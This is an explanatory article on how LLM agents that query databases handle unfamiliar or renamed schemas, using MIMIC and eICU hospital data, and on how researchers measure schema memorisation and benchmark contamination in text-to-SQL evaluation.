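# How LLM Agents That Query Databases Cope with Unfamiliar Schemas

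## How a database agent works and what can change in a schema

A database agent is a large language model (LLM) that answers questions in ordinary language by querying a database. If a doctor asks how many women came in through the emergency room, the agent finds where the database keeps that information, writes a query, runs it and reports the number. The query must use the exact names of the tables and columns. An agent can look those names up, infer them from the question, or recall them from training, but it can recall them only if the database's structure is public. A hospital's own table names are probably not on the web, so the hospital needs to know which method produced a good benchmark score.

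### Tables, keys and queries

A relational database stores data in tables, each like a spreadsheet. A column holds one kind of information, such as patients' sex, and a row holds one record, such as the data for one patient. Keys link the tables. For example, a hospital might give every patient a number and keep a table with one row per patient. The number is that table's primary key, so no two rows share it. Another table, with one row per hospital stay, includes the patient's number as a foreign key, so a patient with three stays appears in three rows. The tables, their columns and these links make up the schema.

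SQL is the standard language for querying such a database. `SELECT` names what to return, `FROM` names a table, `JOIN ... ON` adds another table and states which key links the two, and `WHERE` sets conditions on the rows. If a table name is misspelt, the whole query fails.

Researchers call the step from question to query text-to-SQL. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, write it as a search for the most probable query $\hat{Q}$ given a question $q$ and a schema $S$:

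$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

Many benchmarks put all of $S$ in the prompt. This is awkward for large schemas, such as those of the company databases in Spider 2.0, a text-to-SQL benchmark, which often have more than a thousand columns. A database agent can instead start with little or none of $S$ and collect it with tools, which is called schema exploration. The agent also has to do schema linking, which means matching words in the question to tables and columns. A word can have more than one match. Dave and colleagues point out that "name" in a film database could be the actor's or the director's.

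### The agent's loop

*From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) introduces EHR-ChatQA, a benchmark in which an agent answers questions about electronic health records for a user played by another language model. The agent has six tools. `table_search` lists the tables, and `column_search` returns a table's columns with three sample rows. Two more tools search the values stored in a column, one by text and the other by similarity of meaning. `web_search` fetches medical knowledge, and `sql_execute` runs a query. The agent reads the question, explores the schema, checks the spelling of the values it needs in the database, runs a query, reads the result, and then either answers or goes back a step.

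One published run concerns patients admitted in the past 90 days with a family history of breast cancer. The agent listed the tables, opened `admissiondiagnoses` and `diagnosiscodes`, and asked the user which conditions to count. It then searched the diagnosis descriptions for "family", opened the admissions table, searched the descriptions again for "breast", and ran a query joining three tables, which returned one patient. Searching the descriptions mattered because the database lists the condition as "family history of malignant neoplasm of breast", which an exact match on "breast cancer" would have missed.

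In another run on the same question, the agent saw the same list of tables but opened the wrong ones. It searched the names of charted items, such as vital signs, for "family history" and "cancer", found nothing, searched again, and never looked at `diagnosiscodes`. It then told the user that the database might not record the information. When the user settled for a count of all patients admitted in the last 90 days, the agent returned 38, from a query whose cutoff date was nearly three days too early. None of the calls in this run returned an error message.

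Across the seven models that Lee and colleagues tested, agents averaged 7.8 tool calls per task when the user only added conditions, and 12.1 when the user changed goals midway. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) stresses that each call both performs an operation and shows the agent part of its environment. The agent can draw only on what its prompt and calls have shown it and what it learned in training.

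### MIMIC and eICU

MIMIC-III is the oldest of three public databases that recur in research on hospital data. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) describes it as covering over forty thousand critical care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Its 26 tables hold vital signs, laboratory results, medications, clinical notes, billing codes and deaths. The hospital used two intensive care systems in those years, CareVue and MetaVision, which recorded fluid intake so differently that the database's builders kept their fluid data in separate tables.

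MIMIC-IV covers the same hospital from 2008 to 2022 and adds emergency department patients. It includes 364,627 people, 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 intensive care stays (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024).

*eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) describes the eICU database, which covers over 200,000 intensive care stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The data were collected through a remote monitoring programme run by Philips. Separate interfaces carry laboratory results, vital signs and other types of data into the database. A care unit without a laboratory interface contributes no laboratory results, even if its staff took the measurements.

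The builders of all three removed identifying details, but the records still describe real people's care in detail. Only credentialed users can therefore access MIMIC, and they must complete a course in human subjects research and sign a data use agreement. Pollard and colleagues set similar conditions for eICU.

None of this hides the schema. MIMIC's open documentation lists and describes every table in MIMIC-III, and its *Local database setup* page links to public scripts that create the tables. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV Clinical Database Demo*, released a 100-patient sample that anyone can download without credentialing and that has the same schema as the equivalent full version. The data use agreement of PhysioNet, the repository that distributes the data, also requires researchers who openly publish results to contribute their code to a repository open to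 the research community. Each such study can put more queries online, with the table and column names they contain. A model trained on web text can therefore learn the schema without seeing a patient record, and Lee and colleagues report that leading models often have.

### One question, two sets of names

Take the question "How many female patients came in through the emergency room?" MIMIC-IV keeps the patient's sex in `patients` and the place the patient came from in `admissions`. The two tables share `subject_id`, the patient's number, which MIMIC documents as the primary key of `patients`. A model that remembers the schema can write the query with no lookup at all:

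```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT p.subject_id)
FROM patients AS p
JOIN admissions AS a ON a.subject_id = p.subject_id
WHERE p.gender = 'F'
  AND a.admission_location = 'EMERGENCY ROOM';
```

`COUNT(DISTINCT ...)` counts each patient once, however many stays that patient had.

Lee and colleagues test their agents on renamed copies, which are databases with the same content and structure but new table and column names. In their version of MIMIC-IV, `patients` becomes `demographics`, `subject_id` becomes `patientid`, `admissions` becomes `hospitaladmissions` and `admission_location` becomes `admitsource`. If an agent runs the recalled query on this copy, SQLite, the benchmark's database software, stops with the message `no such table: patients`. This is a loud error, because the query returns nothing that could be mistaken for an answer and the message identifies the problem.

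Recovery is routine for an agent with search tools. `table_search` returns seventeen names, among them `demographics` and `hospitaladmissions`. `column_search` on those two shows `patientid` in both, a `gender` column with entries such as `f`, and a column called `admitsource`. A value search for "emergency" in `admitsource` turns up `emergency room`. The agent can now write:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT d.patientid)
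FROM demographics AS d
JOIN hospitaladmissions AS h ON h.patientid = d.patientid
WHERE d.gender = 'f'
  AND h.admitsource = 'emergency room';
```

In this example, the benchmark's copy stores all its values in lower case, while MIMIC-IV writes `EMERGENCY ROOM` in capitals. If the agent corrects the names but leaves `'F'` and `'EMERGENCY ROOM'` as it remembered them, no row matches, because SQLite's text comparisons are case-sensitive. The query then returns 0, which a hurried user may well believe.

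### Silent errors

A silent error is a wrong query that runs without an error message and returns a plausible answer. Spelling is a minor cause, but the errors that are harder to eliminate come from questions that fit the schema in more than one way, such as Lee and colleagues' example, "How many emergency patients are there?"

The word "emergency" could refer to the type of admission or to its source. In MIMIC-IV, as MIMIC documents it, `admission_type` classifies the urgency of the admission and takes nine values, including `EW EMER.`, `DIRECT EMER.` and `URGENT`. `admission_location` records where the patient was before arriving, and one of its values is `EMERGENCY ROOM`. So an agent might run either of these:

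```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id) FROM admissions
WHERE admission_type IN ('EW EMER.', 'DIRECT EMER.');

SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id) FROM admissions
WHERE admission_location = 'EMERGENCY ROOM';
```

Both queries are valid SQL and return a number. Adding `URGENT` to the list in the upper query gives another number. A manager planning emergency room staffing presumably wants the count by location, while a researcher studying acute illness may want the count by type. The table and column names don't show which count the user wants, so the agent has to ask or find documentation of how the hospital uses the term.

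If a query uses a table name that no longer exists, the database returns an error message, and an agent with search tools can respond to it. Experiments that rename parts of a database therefore test the agent mostly on visible errors. After other schema changes, the old query still runs and can return wrong results without any warning.

### Kinds of schema shift

Schema shift is any difference between the schema an agent was trained, tuned or tested on and the one it must now query. Its mildest form is meaningful renaming, where the new name still describes the content, as when `demographics` replaces `patients`. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026), a study of software that checks clinical notes against hospital tables, renames MIMIC-III's `CHARTEVENTS` to `VITALS_TIMESERIES`. Database maintainers also rename columns outside experiments. Johnson and colleagues record in the MIMIC-III release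 notes that version 1.3 changed the name of the unit-of-measurement column from `UOM` to `VALUEUOM` in three tables.

Opaque renaming replaces descriptive names with codes that don't indicate what a table or column holds. Khoeurn and colleagues copied 30 databases and gave every table and column a code such as `t_8e107` or `c_06e4c`, leaving the data unchanged. An agent cannot infer from `c_06e4c` that the column holds, for example, admission dates, so it must get the meaning from sample rows, written descriptions or a lookup that pairs business terms with codes. An old query returns an error after either sort of renaming, but opaque names make the query much harder to repair.

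Added tables or columns break few existing queries. Version 2.0 of MIMIC-IV introduced the `omr` table, which holds blood pressure, height, weight and other readings from both inpatient and outpatient visits. A query that takes blood pressure from the intensive care charts still runs after the update. Whether it is still the right query depends on the question, because the two sources record blood pressure on different occasions.

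Maintainers also split and merge tables. `IOEVENTS` in MIMIC-III once held both fluid intake and output; version 1.2 divided it into `INPUTEVENTS_CV` for patients monitored with CareVue, `INPUTEVENTS_MV` for those monitored with MetaVision, and `OUTPUTEVENTS` for all patients. A query on `IOEVENTS` now returns an error. But an agent that replaces it with only `INPUTEVENTS_CV` will compute an average fluid intake that leaves out every MetaVision patient, and nothing in the result will show the omission. Merging can make joins unnecessary. In eICU, a single `patient` table holds both the patient's sex and the source of the hospital admission, so the emergency room question above needs no join.

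Changes in how data is recorded are the hardest to notice, because every table and column name can stay the same. Strictly, recording conventions are not part of the schema, but queries depend on them just as much. The MIMIC-III admissions table stores nearly all its text in upper case, so an exact match written for capitals fails on the lower-case copies that Lee and colleagues use. According to Johnson and colleagues, the numbers that identify some laboratory tests in MIMIC-IV changed by accident between versions 2.2 and 3.0, and version 3.1 restored them. In version 3.0, a query that used one of the old numbers would have returned a different test or nothing. Conventions also differ between hospital databases. eICU stores a prescription as one string, such as "clopidogrel bisulfate 75 mg po tabs", while MIMIC-IV has separate columns for the drug, the dose and the unit.

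### Measuring success

The usual score is execution accuracy: the share of questions for which the agent's query returns the same result as the gold query, the reference query whose result counts as correct. Dave and colleagues give the formula

$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\big(f(\hat{Q}_i, D_i) = f(Q_i, D_i)\big)$$

where $f(Q, D)$ is the result of running query $Q$ on database $D$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two results agree and 0 otherwise. If 150 of 200 results agree, execution accuracy is 75%. Comparing results is fairer than comparing the text of the queries, since two differently worded queries can be equally right.

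It is also lenient, because a wrong query can return the right result by coincidence. Dave and colleagues warn that small databases make this more likely. For example, the correct answer to the breast cancer question in EHR-ChatQA is 1, and many wrong queries could also return 1 from its database, which was cut from a 100-patient demo. A stricter test runs each query on several databases with the same schema but different contents, and accepts it only if its result matches the gold query's every time. The gold queries can also be wrong. Dave and colleagues cite expert audits that found annotation errors in more than half of the examined items in two widely used test sets, enough to change rankings.

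A single success rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Lee and colleagues ran each task five times. On the conversations where the user only adds conditions, OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model and the best they tested, had an average success rate of 81.3%. It solved 96.5% of those tasks at least once and 57.7% all five times.

Precision, recall and F1 apply where the output is a set of items, such as the columns an agent selects during schema linking. Precision is the share of selected items that are correct. Recall is the share of correct items that the agent selected. F1 combines the two:

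$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The renamed emergency room query uses four columns: `patientid` in each of the two tables, `gender` and `admitsource`. Suppose an agent selects five columns: both `patientid` columns, `gender`, `admissionid` and `admissiontype`. Three of its five are correct, so precision is 0.60. It found three of the four it needed, so recall is 0.75, and F1 is 0.67. The two extra columns would have done little harm if the agent had also selected `admitsource`. Without `admitsource`, it cannot write the correct query, though it can still use `admissiontype` to write one that runs.

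## What it means for a model to have memorised a schema

Suppose a model writes `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM patients` without looking up the schema, and the query works on MIMIC. The model could have written the same query whether it learned the table name from MIMIC's documentation, saw the whole query in a benchmark, or guessed the name, since most people would call a hospital's table of patients `patients`.

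### Four kinds of knowledge

Researchers use "memorisation" loosely for several abilities, and a model can have one of them without the others.

| What the model can do | How to test it | What else could explain a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Recite the schema of a named database | Turn off search and tools, ask for the tables, columns and keys, and compare the reply with the documentation | Lucky guesses at common names such as `gender` |
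| Reproduce a benchmark's gold queries | Give a benchmark question and the database's name but no schema, and compare the model's query with the gold query word for word | Queries so short that most people would write them the same way |
| Infer names from convention | Hide some names in a schema that the model cannot have seen, and count how many it restores | A "new" schema that borrows from a public one |
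| Know the stored data | Ask for an unpublished fact about the rows, with no way to run a query | Totals and values that the documentation lists |

Strictly speaking, a model has memorised a schema if it can produce names that belong to a particular database from training alone, which is what the recital test measures. Memorising gold queries is different, because they mention only the columns they use. A model can memorise hundreds of them and still be unable to list the rest of the tables, while a model trained on the documentation may know every column without having seen any benchmark questions.

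Claims that a model has memorised data need the most care when the records are medical. MIMIC's documentation page for the MIMIC-III patients table gives its row count, 46,520, so a model that produces this number has probably read the page and not the patients' records. The same applies to `EMERGENCY ROOM` and the other values listed in the documentation. A test for memorised records would ask for a count that a credentialed researcher could compute but that nobody has published. None of the experiments below does this. In all of them the model writes names or queries, and if a query runs, the database supplies the answer.

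### Gemini's account of MIMIC

*Towards Error-Free EHRs* prints the full response Google's Gemini gave when asked to describe MIMIC's tables and columns without using web search. Gemini named eleven tables and listed columns for six. It explained that `subject_id` identifies a person, `hadm_id` a hospital admission and `icustay_id` a stay in intensive care, and that queries use these three to join the tables. It added that the database shifts each patient's dates by a random offset and obscures the ages of patients over 89.

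The privacy details are right. According to PhysioNet, MIMIC-IV shifts all dates for a given `subject_id` by the same amount, which keeps the time between two measurements intact, and the MIMIC-III documentation confirms the special treatment of patients over 89. The join keys are also right, at least for MIMIC-III, which groups its data by `SUBJECT_ID` and `HADM_ID`. *MIMIC-Extract* (2019), a pipeline that turns MIMIC-III into tables for machine learning, indexes its patient table by all three columns.

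Gemini mentioned three versions of MIMIC but didn't say which one it was describing. It can't have been MIMIC-II, where the patient table is `D_PATIENTS` and the column for sex is `SEX`, according to PhysioNet's user guide. Most of the details that differ between the two later versions point to MIMIC-III:

| Gemini's account | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| `dob` (date of birth) in `PATIENTS` | `DOB` | No birth date; `anchor_age` and `anchor_year` instead |
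| `startdate` and `enddate` in `PRESCRIPTIONS` | `STARTDATE` and `ENDDATE` | `STARTTIME` and `STOPTIME` |
| `INPUTEVENTS` | `INPUTEVENTS_CV` and `INPUTEVENTS_MV` | `INPUTEVENTS` |

`INPUTEVENTS` is the exception, and it is not the only trace of MIMIC-IV. Gemini's answer also mentioned modules and was organised around "core" tables. According to PhysioNet, version 1.0 of MIMIC-IV had three modules, and the one called `core` held the patients, admissions and transfers tables. Gemini's core had `ICUSTAYS` in place of transfers. Its answer was therefore mostly MIMIC-III, with some MIMIC-IV mixed in.

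Ten of the eleven table names exactly match tables in MIMIC-III, which has 26, so precision is 0.91 and recall is 0.38. The low recall is weak evidence of how much Gemini knew, because the prompt didn't ask for a complete list. The unusual column names are better evidence of memorisation than either figure, because a model could guess `gender` but would be unlikely to produce `hadm_id` or `dose_val_rx` without having read them. Memory is still by far the best explanation, although this is one reply to one prompt and the ban on web search was only an instruction.

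Mixing versions can make queries fail. For example, a query that computes ages from `dob` fails on the official MIMIC-IV, which has no such column. The same query could have found its column in the version of MIMIC-IV that Lee and colleagues started from. Their table of renamings gives the original `patients` table a `dob` column, along with a `row_id` that the official release also lacks. Because copies of MIMIC-IV can have different schemas, researchers have to check the schema a model recites against the exact copy that the agent will query.

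Benchmarks add more versions. *Value-grounded schema-graph reasoning for auditable Text-to-SQL in electronic medical records* (2026) describes MIMICSQL, a set of 10,000 questions and queries derived from MIMIC-III. MIMICSQL keeps `SUBJECT_ID` and `HADM_ID`, but its `DEMOGRAPHIC` table has one row per admission. `COUNT(*)` therefore counts admissions on `DEMOGRAPHIC` but people on MIMIC-III's `PATIENTS`, so a model that mixes up the two layouts can return a plausible number that is too high.

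### Gold queries written without a database

Memorised queries are easier to detect than memorised schemas, because the benchmark supplies the exact text to compare. *LuthorSQL* (Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the agent in its system, for memorised queries. Opus received a question and the name of a database, with no schema, tools or database access, and wrote one query. The researchers then ran the query to see whether it returned the gold result, and compared its text with the gold query, ignoring differences in spacing, capitals and quotation marks.

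They used four public question sets. Spider-Realistic reworks questions from Spider, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. KaggleDBQA is a smaller benchmark with eight databases in its test set. The other two come from BIRD, a benchmark of large databases with messy values.

| Question set | Questions | Right result, no schema | Gold query verbatim | Right result with the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
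| Spider-Realistic | 508 | 94.69% | 92.3% | 92.72% |
| KaggleDBQA | 185 | 79.46% | 53.0% | 76.22% |
| BIRD training questions | 348 | 79.31% | 48.3% | 80.17% |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | 500 | 86.20% | 58.4% | not tested |

On the BIRD training questions, Opus was right 276 times without the database and 279 times with it. On the other two sets where a comparison is possible, it did slightly better without the database. The BIRD questions are public and were probably in Opus's training data. When Memon and colleagues call these questions held out, they mean only that they didn't use them to train the adapters for their own small model.

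The verbatim matches include details that no question could suggest, such as each dataset's table-name abbreviations and its use of backticks around column names. On roughly 31% of the BIRD training questions, Opus also returned the right result with a query that differed from the gold one. It can't have copied the gold text for these, but it must have used the right table and column names, because a query with a wrong name doesn't run. These answers suggest that Opus had memorised the schema or was very good at guessing the names.

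A verbatim match is weaker evidence when the query is short. If a question asks for the number of continents and the table is called `continents`, then `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM continents` is the obvious query. So Memon and colleagues added a test that doesn't involve SQL. They cut each benchmark question after half its words and asked Opus to finish it, giving one set of agents the dataset's name and withholding it from another. The name should make little difference if the second half is merely predictable, but it should help a great deal if the model has learned the questions as part of that dataset.

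Opus completed 91 of 100 BIRD Mini-Dev questions word for word when given the dataset's name and 25 without it. The figures were 77 and 8 for the BIRD training questions, and 66 and 4 for KaggleDBQA. The comparison probably understates memorisation, because a model that has learned a question well may complete it without the name.

Spider-Realistic gave only 22 and 16 on the completion test, although Opus reproduced 92.3% of its gold queries. This is probably because Spider-Realistic rewords Spider's questions but keeps the queries, so a model that had learned Spider would know the queries but not the new wording. Spider's queries are also fairly simple, so some are easy to reproduce by chance. The completion test alone would have shown little sign of memory in the set where Opus reproduced the most gold queries.

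An agent with tools gets the same score as one working blind, but this doesn't show that it is also just reciting. When Opus had the database and answered all 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set, 20.9% of its queries matched the gold text. On Mini-Dev, a subset of those questions, 58.4% matched when it had no database. Opus apparently writes more of its own queries when it can look at the data, and Memon and colleagues found that its accuracy held up on renamed copies and on databases published after its training. The blind scores show only that, on these public sets, a high score isn't enough to tell whether an agent explores or remembers.

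Errors in the gold queries offer another way to look for memorisation. BIRD's maintainers revised their answers in 2025, changing the expected result for 83 development questions. A model that had memorised the old answers should match them more often than the new ones. Opus, which also saw candidate queries from LuthorSQL in this run, matched the old result on 39 of these questions and the new one on 26. LuthorSQL alone matched 15 old results and 24 new ones. The numbers are too small to be statistically significant, but the method is a good one because correct reasoning would not lead a model to repeat an annotator's mistake.

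### How much a model can guess

Before attributing a correct name to memory, a researcher needs to know how often a model would infer it. In *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?*, Chakrabarti, Yang and colleagues (2026) hid parts of several hundred schemas and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to restore them. They hid one kind of element at a time, for example by replacing every table name with a placeholder, and left the rest of the schema visible.

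GPT-4o-mini restored hidden elements more often when the visible part of the schema held a clue. For example, if a table called `orders` has a column `customer_id` and another table is called `customers`, the link between them is easy to infer. The model restored 69% of the foreign keys with such clues and 29% of those without. For ordinary columns the shares were 61% and 19%, and for table names 35% and 20%. A foreign key counted as restored only if the model got both tables and the columns on each side right, and a synonym for a hidden name counted as wrong.

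Most hidden columns had no clue, so the overall share of columns restored was about 26%. That is a lot for names that the model couldn't see. It also means that a correct name is sometimes weak evidence of memory, and Bayes' theorem shows how weak. Let $M$ mean that the model learned this schema in training, and let $C$ mean that it writes a hidden name correctly. Then

$$\frac{\Pr(M \mid C)}{\Pr(\neg M \mid C)} = \frac{\Pr(C \mid M)}{\Pr(C \mid \neg M)} \times \frac{\Pr(M)}{\Pr(\neg M)}$$

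A correct answer multiplies the odds that the model memorised the schema by the middle fraction, whose numerator can't exceed 1. If a model restores 61% of columns with clues by inference alone, one correct answer multiplies the odds by at most 1/0.61, or about 1.6. For a column without a clue, the limit is about 5.3. Several correct names are stronger evidence than one, but their factors can't simply be multiplied together because the names aren't independent. A model whose naming habits match the designer's will get many of the names right at once.

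The percentages are rough for two reasons. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that their sorting of clues doesn't show whether the model reasoned its way to a name or followed a learned design convention. Many of the schemas also come from public repositories and open-source applications, so GPT-4o-mini may have been trained on some of them. If it was, the true rate of inference is lower, and a correct name is somewhat better evidence of memorisation than the calculation suggests. A stronger model would probably guess better, which would make a correct name weaker evidence.

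### Spider and Termite

The cleanest way to measure inference is to use a schema that no model could have been trained on. In one of the early studies of this kind, *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024) built Termite, a set of ten new databases and 202 questions modelled on Spider's validation set. They wrote the databases by hand instead of adapting public ones, and they distribute the files encrypted, with the password alongside, so that people can open them but search engines and web crawlers can't.

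The researchers hid a quarter of the column names in each table, removed the sample rows, and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to fill in the missing names. It restored 33.42% of them on Spider and 13.21% on Termite, averaged over databases. The Termite figure is an estimate of what GPT-3.5 could restore by inference, and the extra 20 percentage points on Spider indicate memory. That memory was uneven, as GPT-3.5 restored every hidden column name in two Spider databases and none in six others.

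GPT-3.5 also wrote more accurate queries for Spider than for Termite, except at the hardest level. Its accuracy was 90% on Spider and 74% on Termite for easy questions, 49% and 28% for hard ones, and about 31% on both for the hardest. To check whether Termite was simply a harder test, ten people who knew SQL answered multiple-choice questions drawn from both sets. They averaged 91% on Spider and 94% on Termite. But most of Termite's databases have Italian names, such as `farmacia` (pharmacy) and `voli` (flights). If their columns do too, a model trained mainly on English would restore fewer of them even with no memory of Spider, and testing Italian-speaking volunteers wouldn't reveal this difficulty.

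Ranaldi and colleagues then removed the foreign keys and the sample rows from the schemas they showed GPT-3.5. They reasoned that losing the keys would barely lower the accuracy of a model that remembers how Spider's tables join. On hard questions, accuracy stayed at 49% on Spider, as they predicted, and fell from 28% to 23% on Termite. On medium questions, though, accuracy fell slightly more on Spider than on Termite. The biggest fall was 12 points, on Termite's easy questions, and it can't be due to the missing keys because an easy question uses only one table. Termite has about fifty easy questions, so 12 points is around six answers, a difference that could be due to chance or the loss of the sample rows.

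The study concludes that contamination is the main cause of the inflated scores. There is good evidence that the model had memorised Spider data, but the results are too noisy to show how much of the accuracy gap memorisation explains. The numbers come from a single model that is now several generations old, but later researchers still use the study's design, comparing a public database with one that the model can't have seen.

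### `subject_id` at an unseen hospital

Suppose a hospital that has never published its schema installs an agent. Before looking anything up, the agent writes a query with the column `subject_id`, but the hospital's column is called `patientid`. The agent may have remembered `subject_id` from another schema, followed a naming convention, or simply made an error.

Calling `subject_id` an error doesn't explain why the model wrote it. The model can't be remembering this hospital's schema, but it could be remembering MIMIC, whose three generations all identify patients by `subject_id`, as do the benchmarks and research code built on them. It could also be following convention, since many databases end their keys in `_id` and medical researchers often call the people they study "subjects". Convention alone would more naturally produce `patient_id`, though, because both the hospital and the person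 asking the question talk about patients.

The names around `subject_id` give a better indication of its source. If the same query contains `hadm_id` or `icustay_id`, the source is almost certainly MIMIC. If `subject_id` is the only unusual name, a researcher could adapt the half-question test by asking the model many times to query an invented hospital's database and mentioning MIMIC in half of the prompts. If `subject_id` appears mostly when the prompt mentions MIMIC, the model is recalling that particular database. If it appears about as often without the mention, the model has come to use one database's name as its default for hospitals in general. Memory and convention are then hard to distinguish, because a model also learns conventions from examples.

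In the hospital example, the model has most likely remembered MIMIC's real schema and applied it to the wrong database. This usually does little harm, because the wrong name causes an obvious error. The harm is greater if the hospital does have a `subject_id` somewhere, perhaps in a table of patients enrolled in clinical trials, because the recalled query may then run and count only the trial participants. If the hospital had copied MIMIC's layout for its own research database, `subject_id` would be correct, but the agent would still have used it without checking the schema.

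## New names that keep their meaning

Suppose a hospital had the same tables as MIMIC-III but renamed `PRESCRIPTIONS` to `MEDICATION_ORDERS` and its `DRUG` column to `DRUG_NAME`. A query written from memory would fail, as in the emergency room example, but an agent with search tools could find the new names in a call or two.

If memory only saves an agent from looking up a database's table and column names, renaming them should hardly affect its accuracy. Renaming will matter more if the agent skips the lookup, or if memory also supplies things that a list of names leaves out, such as which of three similar tables holds a bedside reading. Researchers can measure the effect by running the same agent on a database and on a renamed copy. In two such comparisons, an agent working on MIMIC-III lost almost five points of accuracy, while an agent working on BIRD databases lost none.

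### How EHR-INSPECTOR checks a clinical note

*Towards Error-Free EHRs* introduces EHR-INSPECTOR, the MIMIC-III agent, which compares clinical notes with the hospital's tables. If a doctor writes that a patient had no fever from day 3 to day 5, the temperature readings for those days should agree. EHR-INSPECTOR looks for the readings and labels the statement consistent or inconsistent.

To build a test set, eight annotators who knew hospital record systems checked 8,042 items, such as laboratory tests and drugs, from 105 notes against 14 MIMIC-III tables. They marked an item inconsistent if any detail conflicted with the tables or no record supported the item. About 27% of the items were inconsistent.

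EHR-INSPECTOR processes a note in steps similar to the annotators'. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the tests below, splits the note by topic and turns phrases such as "postoperative day 3" into dates. It then picks out the terms that match something the hospital records. MIMIC-III has over 14,000 kinds of recorded item, too many for one prompt, so the prompt first lists only the items on file for this patient, each with its most common values. The model searches the rest through an index of groups and subgroups. It drops past history and future plans because the tables mostly cover the current stay. Finally, it checks each remaining term with tools and gives a verdict.

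Two of the eight tools find the stored name of an item, one by spelling and the other by meaning, so that "WBC" leads to "White Blood Cells". Two others describe the database, one by returning an item's ten most frequent values and the other by showing which categories and items each table contains. The remaining four fetch a patient's records by time, value or both.

Recall here is the share of the annotators' items that EHR-INSPECTOR classified correctly. Precision is the share of the items EHR-INSPECTOR picked out that it classified correctly. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judges whether each classification is correct. Under the lenient standard, it accepts any clinically reasonable route to a verdict. For example, if a note contains "no rash", EHR-INSPECTOR may check it against a record of intact skin even though the annotators used a record called "Rash".

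### What the new names cost EHR-INSPECTOR

The researchers renamed the tables and nearly all their columns, then ran EHR-INSPECTOR again. Some of the new names barely differ from the old ones, such as `ITEM_ID` for `ITEMID`. Others replace one shared name with several. MIMIC-III uses `CHARTTIME` for the time of an observation in five of these tables, while the renamed copy uses `OBSERVED_AT`, `COLLECTED_AT`, `MEASURED_AT`, `CHART_AT` and `RECORDED_AT`.

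Lenient F1 fell from 74.44 to 69.73. Nearly all of the loss was in recall:

| Type of note | Recall, original names | Recall, new names | Precision, original names | Precision, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 75.59 | 63.90 | 66.99 | 68.62 |
| Physician notes | 82.06 | 73.06 | 78.33 | 77.60 |
| Nursing notes | 75.60 | 66.51 | 73.98 | 72.10 |

A wrong verdict lowers both recall and precision, but an item that EHR-INSPECTOR never picks out lowers only recall. So the table suggests that it judged fewer items and got about the same share of them right. Dividing recall by precision gives a rough idea of how many fewer:

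$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} \approx \frac{\text{correct}/\text{annotated}}{\text{correct}/\text{picked out}} = \frac{\text{picked out}}{\text{annotated}}$$

For discharge summaries, this ratio fell from 1.13 to 0.93, or about 17% fewer items. For physician and nursing notes, it fell by about 10%. These estimates are rough because the researchers averaged their scores over notes, and because one annotated item can correspond to several that EHR-INSPECTOR picked out.

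These omissions are silent errors, although no query returned a wrong number. If a hospital used EHR-INSPECTOR to look for wrong doses, its staff would presumably read a list of the discrepancies it found. A dose the tool never checked would be missing from that list, just like a dose it checked and found correct. After the renaming, the tool's verdicts would be about as reliable as before, but the tool would check less of each note, and the staff would have no way to tell.

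It's unclear why new table and column names should make EHR-INSPECTOR pick out fewer items. Item names such as "Heart Rate" are values stored in the rows, so renaming doesn't change them, and the model should still be able to match them with the words in a note. The published scores cover the whole process and don't show at which step the missing items were lost.

Part of the loss may come from the test setup. The published prompt tells the model to copy the spelling of each item from the columns `LABEL` and `DRUG`, but both columns have new names in the renamed copy. If the prompt wasn't updated, it referred the model to columns that no longer existed, which would be easy to fix. The published list of new names also gives two names for `D_ITEMS`, the table that explains item codes: `CLINICAL_ITEM_REF` and `ITEM_INFORMATION`. If both were in the copy, the agent had to choose between two tables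 where MIMIC-III has one.

### How much of the loss could be chance

The comparison uses the same 22 notes on which the researchers developed EHR-INSPECTOR. They had therefore repeatedly adjusted its prompts and tools using the original names, but never using the new ones.

There is also only one renamed run, and the run it is compared with was a good one. The researchers ran EHR-INSPECTOR three times on the original names and had the judge score each run three times, which gives nine sets of scores. The figures in the table above for the original names are the first scoring of the first run, and that run was the best of the three. Against the average of all nine, the loss of recall is 9.8 points for discharge summaries, 7.1 for physician notes and 7.9 for nursing notes, instead of 11.7, 9.0 and 9.1. Averaged equally over the three types of note, the loss of F1 shrinks from 5.1 points to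 3.7. (The study's own figure, 4.7, comes from a slightly different average.)

Even so, chance variation between runs can't explain the loss in recall. For every type of note, recall on the renamed copy is at least 5.7 points below the lowest of the nine scores on the original. Precision on the renamed copy is slightly above the nine-score average for all three types. It is therefore fairly certain that renaming lowers recall on these 22 notes, though the loss could be larger or smaller on others. More runs would help, but Gemini 2.5 Flash took about three hours and $2.50 per note.

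### Do exploration tools matter if the schema is familiar?

In another experiment, the researchers took away EHR-INSPECTOR's tools one category at a time. They did this only on the original names.

| Tools removed | Lenient F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.75 |
| Search for item names | 76.00 |
| Database exploration and common values | 74.45 |
| Retrieval of patient records | 71.25 |

The top row comes from the same run as the 74.44 in the renaming test, and the study doesn't explain why the two figures differ. Removing the exploration tools lowered F1 by 0.3 points, and removing the item search seemed to raise it. But F1 varied by almost two points between ordinary runs with every tool in place, so neither change means much. Only removing the record-retrieval tools changed F1 by clearly more than this variation.

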